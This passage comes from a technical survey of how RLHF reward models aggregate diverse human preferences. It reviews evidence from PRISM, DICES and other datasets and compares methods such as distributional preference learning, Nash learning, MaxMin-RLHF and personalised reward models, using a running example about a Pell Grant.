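Researchers have not confirmed losses as large as the simulated ones in comparisons made by real people, and few datasets would allow the test. According to *MixDPO* (2026), about 115 people supplied the comparisons in a widely used Anthropic dataset, but the release does not identify who made which comparison. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that HelpSteer2, another popular dataset, contains only aggregated scores. The public PRISM dataset does identify its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, but no two of them rated the same item.

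The strongest available test uses PRISM. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained one pooled reward model on 21,474 comparisons from 1,113 participants and tested it on 5,402 comparisons from 278 others. It predicted 64% of their choices. Raj does not report accuracy separately for the majority and the minority, and the gap between them could be wide. A model that was right 70% of the time for four-fifths of people and 40% for the rest would also score 64%.

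Another of Raj's results suggests that people with opposite tastes are rarer in PRISM than in the simulations. For each of 1,394 participants, Raj fitted a straight line relating the model's reward to the score out of 100 that the person gave. Someone who consistently disliked what the pool liked would have a downward-sloping line, and only one participant did. The evidence is limited because the method pulls each person's line towards the average, most strongly when that person gave few informative ratings. Each line also covers every topic, so it could miss someone who agrees with the pool about recipes but disagrees about religion.

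Giving each person a separate line reduced the typical error in predicting scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Demographic labels would have achieved little of this reduction. Raj checked age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English, and only a link between gender and how generously people scored remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It explained 1.8% of the variation. Generosity also cancels out when someone compares two responses. The pooled model's poor fit in PRISM therefore seems to come more from differences between individuals than from differences between large social groups.

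Groups do sometimes judge the same sensitive material differently. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. The researchers then trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups, and the models differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness, depending on the groups compared.

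Those gaps are much smaller than the simulation's 30-point difference between majority and minority accuracy at 10:1, though the two measures are not directly comparable. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. The groups' reliability scores for toxicity were between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A simulated group whose members all follow the same instruction lacks this variation, so the group is easier to identify and its loss is easier to see.

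Ali and colleagues also found that keeping every rating, including those that disagreed, reduced the model's toxicity about 53% more than training on majority verdicts did. This supports the earlier warning about discarding split votes, although lower toxicity does not necessarily mean that the model serves a minority better.

Part of the disagreement in PRISM is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in which a participant gave the same response from the same model to the same prompt scores that were at least 15 points apart, and up to 90. The researchers searched for inconsistencies, so the count does not show how common they are. Still, some people who look like a minority on one item may have changed their minds.

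The DICES dataset is better suited to separating noise from lasting differences because 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) uses it to model each person's judgments and identifies perspectives that a majority vote would suppress. But the participants rated safety instead of choosing between responses, and 350 conversations are too few to train a general reward model.

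*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tests finished reward models and finds that they match some social groups' opinions better than others'. These tests are closer to what users experience, but they can't isolate the effect of pooling, because the choice of annotators or the underlying language model could produce the same bias. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes the harm from aggregation as "empirically evident across demographic groups", but much of the evidence it cites concerns the opinions that language models express and does not compare pooled training with an alternative.

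Real comparisons may also understate what minorities lose, because people can only choose among the responses they see. Ali and colleagues describe a study of 15,000 people in five countries, from the project behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). It found that the preferences of 21 leading language models varied much less than people's did. If every candidate answer leaves out the Pell Grant, a low-income student can't choose one that mentions it, and a reward model could predict that student's recorded choices perfectly without learning that the student needed to hear about the grant.

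## Methods for keeping minority preferences and what each requires

When the comparisons include the answers that matter to a minority, developers can keep more of its preferences than a single pooled score does. Their options depend mostly on whether they recorded nothing about the annotators, a code linking each person's comparisons, or details such as the person's group and past conversations.

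### Pooled comparisons with a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, needs only ordinary anonymous comparisons. It gives each response a distribution of scores instead of one number, to cover the different values the response has for different people. In the simpler of its two versions, the model outputs a mean μ(a) and a variance v(a) for response a. When a beats b, the loss is

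−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(v(a) + v(b)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the loss is low when a random draw from a's distribution is likely to exceed a random draw from b's. The second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

The model can detect a divisive response because such a response wins a middling share of comparisons against both good and bad rivals. In the earlier three-option example, *a* beats both *b* and *c* by 60 to 40, although *b* beats *c* by 90 to 10. No set of single scores can reproduce those shares, but the fit becomes almost exact if *a*'s score distribution is very wide. The mean of *a* then rises above that of *b*, so ranking by the mean would again put the majority's favourite first.

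To measure how much hidden context affects a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[v(a)])

The r² measure is the share of all variation in value that comes from differences between responses. The method attributes the rest to hidden context. It was tested on Anthropic's comparison data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The simpler version gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined, even though nothing in the combined data marked which objective applied. The ten-score version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. An r² of 0.53 therefore indicated mixed objectives in one version and a single objective in the other, so the measure is useful for comparing datasets but has no fixed threshold for identifying mixed objectives.

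Developers can also score each response by a low percentile of its distribution, which penalises responses that some annotators would rate very badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. The ten-score version did so in 13.4% of pairs when it used the 1st percentile but 32.1% when it used the mean, so the improvement came entirely from using the low percentile. Accuracy at choosing the more helpful response to harmless prompts fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

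That test mixed two objectives rather than two groups of people, and its data was partly artificial. A model could usually infer the objective from the prompt in the original data, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data according to the opposite objective. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when both applied the same objective.

Scoring by a low percentile can block a response that a small group hates, but it does not help a group obtain something that others would rather skip. In the Pell Grant example, the lowest value for mentioning the grant is −1 and the value for leaving it out is 0, so even a perfectly accurate model would leave it out.

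The method also cannot show who disagrees or why, and careless mistakes can widen a distribution just as lasting differences do. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the responses with the widest distributions before release. This may be the method's best use, since a developer who saw that answers about financial aid divided people could ask students about them.

### Pooled comparisons with other voting rules

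Developers could also replace the Borda count with another voting rule, though pooled comparisons limit the choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, of the rules that award points for each place in a person's ranking, developers can calculate only Borda from pairwise vote shares. Developers can also use Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each option beats. In the three-option example, it chooses a, so the 40% who get nothing from a lose the compromise that Borda gave them.

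Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not give each response a score. Training looks for the equilibrium of a game in which two policies each offer a response and compete for votes. The equilibrium policy would at least tie, on average, with any other policy training could reach. If one option beats all the others and nothing limits how far training can go, the policy always chooses that option. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, it chooses each of them some of the time.

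Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning gives a better guarantee of average utility than RLHF does. In their model, a person prefers x to y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))), where s measures how sharply choices follow utility. (They write β for s, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The distortion of Nash learning, their measure of lost average utility, is at most

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

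This is close to s/2 when s is large. At s = 4.6, the value used for the 43% limit given earlier, Nash learning reaches that limit. The bound holds for any starting policy, any KL limit and any way of choosing pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about s when training has no KL limit, and it can grow exponentially in s when there is one. The exponential loss comes from the earlier case where a tiny minority's option won because nearly all the comparisons involved a third option. Nash learning avoids this loss by using the vote shares directly.

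A good guarantee for average utility does not protect minorities. Nash learning can achieve a perfect distortion of 1 while a minority gets nothing. Suppose 80% of people value option A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 1. Nash learning always chooses A, which gives the highest average utility. In the Pell Grant example, omission wins by 80 to 20, so without a KL limit the Nash policy would never mention the grant.

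### Training for the worst-served group

If developers know which comparisons came from the same person, they can look for groups without asking anyone about income, age or nationality. MaxMin-RLHF, the remedy Chakraborty and colleagues propose alongside their impossibility theorem, does this by expectation-maximisation. The developers choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each. They assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable, then refit each model to the comparisons of the people assigned to it. They repeat both steps until the groups stop changing.

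The second stage trains one policy for everybody. At each step, the algorithm calculates the policy's average reward under each group's reward model and updates the policy to raise the lowest average, with the usual KL penalty.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4 to simulate three pairs of user groups with opposite instructions. Each experiment had 60 training users, and the clustering placed every user in the correct group after four rounds. The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers to 50 prompts with its answers from before this training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won according to each group's preference.

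| Group's preference | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary pupil can understand | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Only a PhD student can understand | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Informative | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

Max-min's largest gains are over a single reward model trained on 10:1 data, where the minority's win rate fell below 50%. But the max-min model seems to have had equal numbers of users from each group, so the 1:1 column is a fairer comparison. Max-min still did better there for all six groups, by 1 to 8 percentage points. With 50 prompts, an 8-point difference is about four answers, so the consistency across groups is better evidence than any single gap.

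Real annotators would probably be harder to cluster than the simulated ones, because the simulated groups had opposite instructions. In the PRISM data, Raj found that people differed more as individuals than as members of large social groups. The max-min objective also does not depend on group size, so a cluster of five people counts as much as a cluster of five thousand. This protects a small minority but gives the same power to a few annotators who answer dishonestly.

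### The missing zero point

A more basic problem is how the algorithm decides which group is worst served. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same number to all of one group's rewards doesn't change that group's predicted choices, but it can change which group has the lowest reward.

If the Pell Grant values are the two groups' rewards, there is no KL penalty, and a share q of answers mentions the grant, then high-income students receive −q on average and low-income students receive 10q. The high-income group has the lower reward whenever q is above 0, so the max-min policy never mentions the grant.

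Subtracting 10 from both of the low-income group's rewards makes a mention worth 0 and an omission −10. The group still prefers a mention by 10, so no comparison could reveal the change. But its average reward is now 10q − 10, and the lower of the two groups' averages is highest at q = 10/11, so the chatbot mentions the grant about 91% of the time. Subtracting any number c between 0 and 11 would give a rate of c/11. The max-min answer could therefore be any rate, depending on the value of c, which the data do not determine.

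Chakraborty and colleagues describe no step that fixes the zero point of each group's reward model. Their algorithm compares the groups' raw rewards, whose zero points may depend on the models' initial weights and the details of training. Models that start from similar weights may end up with similar zero points, though this isn't guaranteed. That could explain why the simulations worked.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study rules that combine the groups' rewards for a response into one number. They prove that, under mild conditions, a rule's ranking of responses is unaffected by adding a constant to one group's rewards only if the rule is a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus a constant. Max-min is among the rules whose ranking can change.

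Developers could avoid the problem by measuring each group's reward against the best that group could get and minimising the largest shortfall. Shirali and colleagues mention a method by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues that minimises a version of this shortfall. In the Pell Grant example, the best possible values are 0 for high-income students and 10 for low-income students, so this rule also produces responses that mention the grant 10/11 of the time. Shirali and colleagues' theorem does not rule out this approach, because how it evaluates a response depends partly on the other responses. For the same reason, adding a response that one group loves could change the choice between the existing ones.

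The groups' rewards may not be on the same scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, more consistent choices produce larger reward differences, so a group that answers more consistently appears to have stronger preferences.

### What an average requires

Shirali and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward across people. Subtracting 10 from the low-income group's rewards would lower the average for both options by 2 without changing their order. The policy would mention the grant because that option has the higher average.

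An average helps this minority because its members have so much at stake. If a mention were worth only 3 to each low-income student, the average would be −0.2 and the model would again leave out the grant. Developers could then count low-income students twice, which would raise the total for mentioning the grant to 0.4. Shirali and colleagues accept that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and call the choice a social and policy question.

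Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons cannot supply this average when people always choose the option they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to people whose choices vary smoothly with the strength of their preference. Developers can do somewhat better if they know that two comparisons came from the same person.

A pooled reward model cannot tell apart a crowd in which everyone picks A 80% of the time and one in which 80% of people always pick A. If a person answered the same question twice, the chance of two votes for A would be 0.8² = 64% in the first crowd and 80% in the second. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of comparisons from the same person to estimate such probabilities, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. They use the estimates to calculate how much people's preferences vary and correct DPO accordingly. The correction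 is approximate, but in a small simulation it moved the policy closer to the one with the highest average reward.

Finding that policy exactly takes much more data. In one version, a member of every group judges every pair of responses, and training uses only the pairs on which all the groups agree. This works because each group's odds of choosing a over b are e raised to the difference between its rewards for a and b. Multiplying the groups' odds adds these differences, and the sum gives the same ranking as the average reward when the groups are equally large. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree.

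Such a method would waste much of the data that matters most to a minority. If high- and low-income students always voted according to their preferences on the Pell Grant, the method would have nothing to learn from. In an experiment with Llama-3-8B and three simulated groups who preferred long, short or medium-length text, though, the method raised the policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. As a more practical alternative, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each group, averaging the models' scores and using the average to relabel the comparisons. This requires enough data from every group and a way to identify its members.

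### Group labels and personal data

When developers know the groups, they can let the reward depend on who is asking. In Zhao and colleagues' method, PAFO, the reward model receives a user ID and examples of the user's past choices along with the prompt. They first train this model on everyone's data, then train a separate copy further on each minority group's data. Finally, they train one model to reproduce the scores of whichever copy specialises in the user's group. Once in use, this final model needs the user's ID and history but no group labels.

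On the two simulated benchmarks, PAFO predicted 75% and 74% of minority users' choices, compared with 57% and 31% for a standard reward model. Accuracy for the majority rose from 88% to 91% on the first benchmark and stayed at 79% on the second. Most of the minority's gain came from using personal data. A simpler personalised model, on which PAFO builds, already reached 70% on both benchmarks, so PAFO's own steps added about 5 points. But two other personalised methods did worse for the minority than the standard model on the first benchmark, at 50% and 34%.

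*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model for each country. It starts with a general reward model and uses PRISM comparisons from seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Israel. For each country, it removes most comparisons on which the general model already agrees with the annotator, then reduces the weight of the rest according to how strongly the general model disagrees.

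With the researchers' tuned settings, the method predicted 63.4% of choices correctly on average, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training on all of a country's data and 58.6% for the general model. It used between a third and a half of the training data. But on the comparisons the researchers class as truly specific to a country, it predicted only 29% correctly, hardly better than the 27% for ordinary training.

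The weighting may be one reason. Oh and colleagues argue that extreme disagreements are more likely to be mistakes and could make a country's model too biased. When they kept the disagreements without reducing their weight, overall accuracy fell to 46.9%. But the weighting also reduces the influence of the preferences that the general model serves worst. If the general model were the pooled one from the Pell Grant example, and the setting that controls the weights were 1, a low-income student's vote for the grant would count as a quarter of a vote. A country's model can also overlook minorities within that country.

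Personalisation suits the Pell Grant case well, because telling one student about the grant does not harm other students. The chatbot would still need some sign that a student has a low income, which students might reasonably not want to share. Without that sign, it needs a default answer for everyone. Shirali and colleagues also argue that a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

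Other questions need a shared answer because one person's choice affects other people. Suppose students disagree about how much of an admissions essay the college chatbot should write. If each student had a model that followed their own preference, some would have whole essays written for them while competing for the same places as students who think this is cheating. Separate reward models can represent what each group wants, but they don't determine whose preference should set the shared rule.
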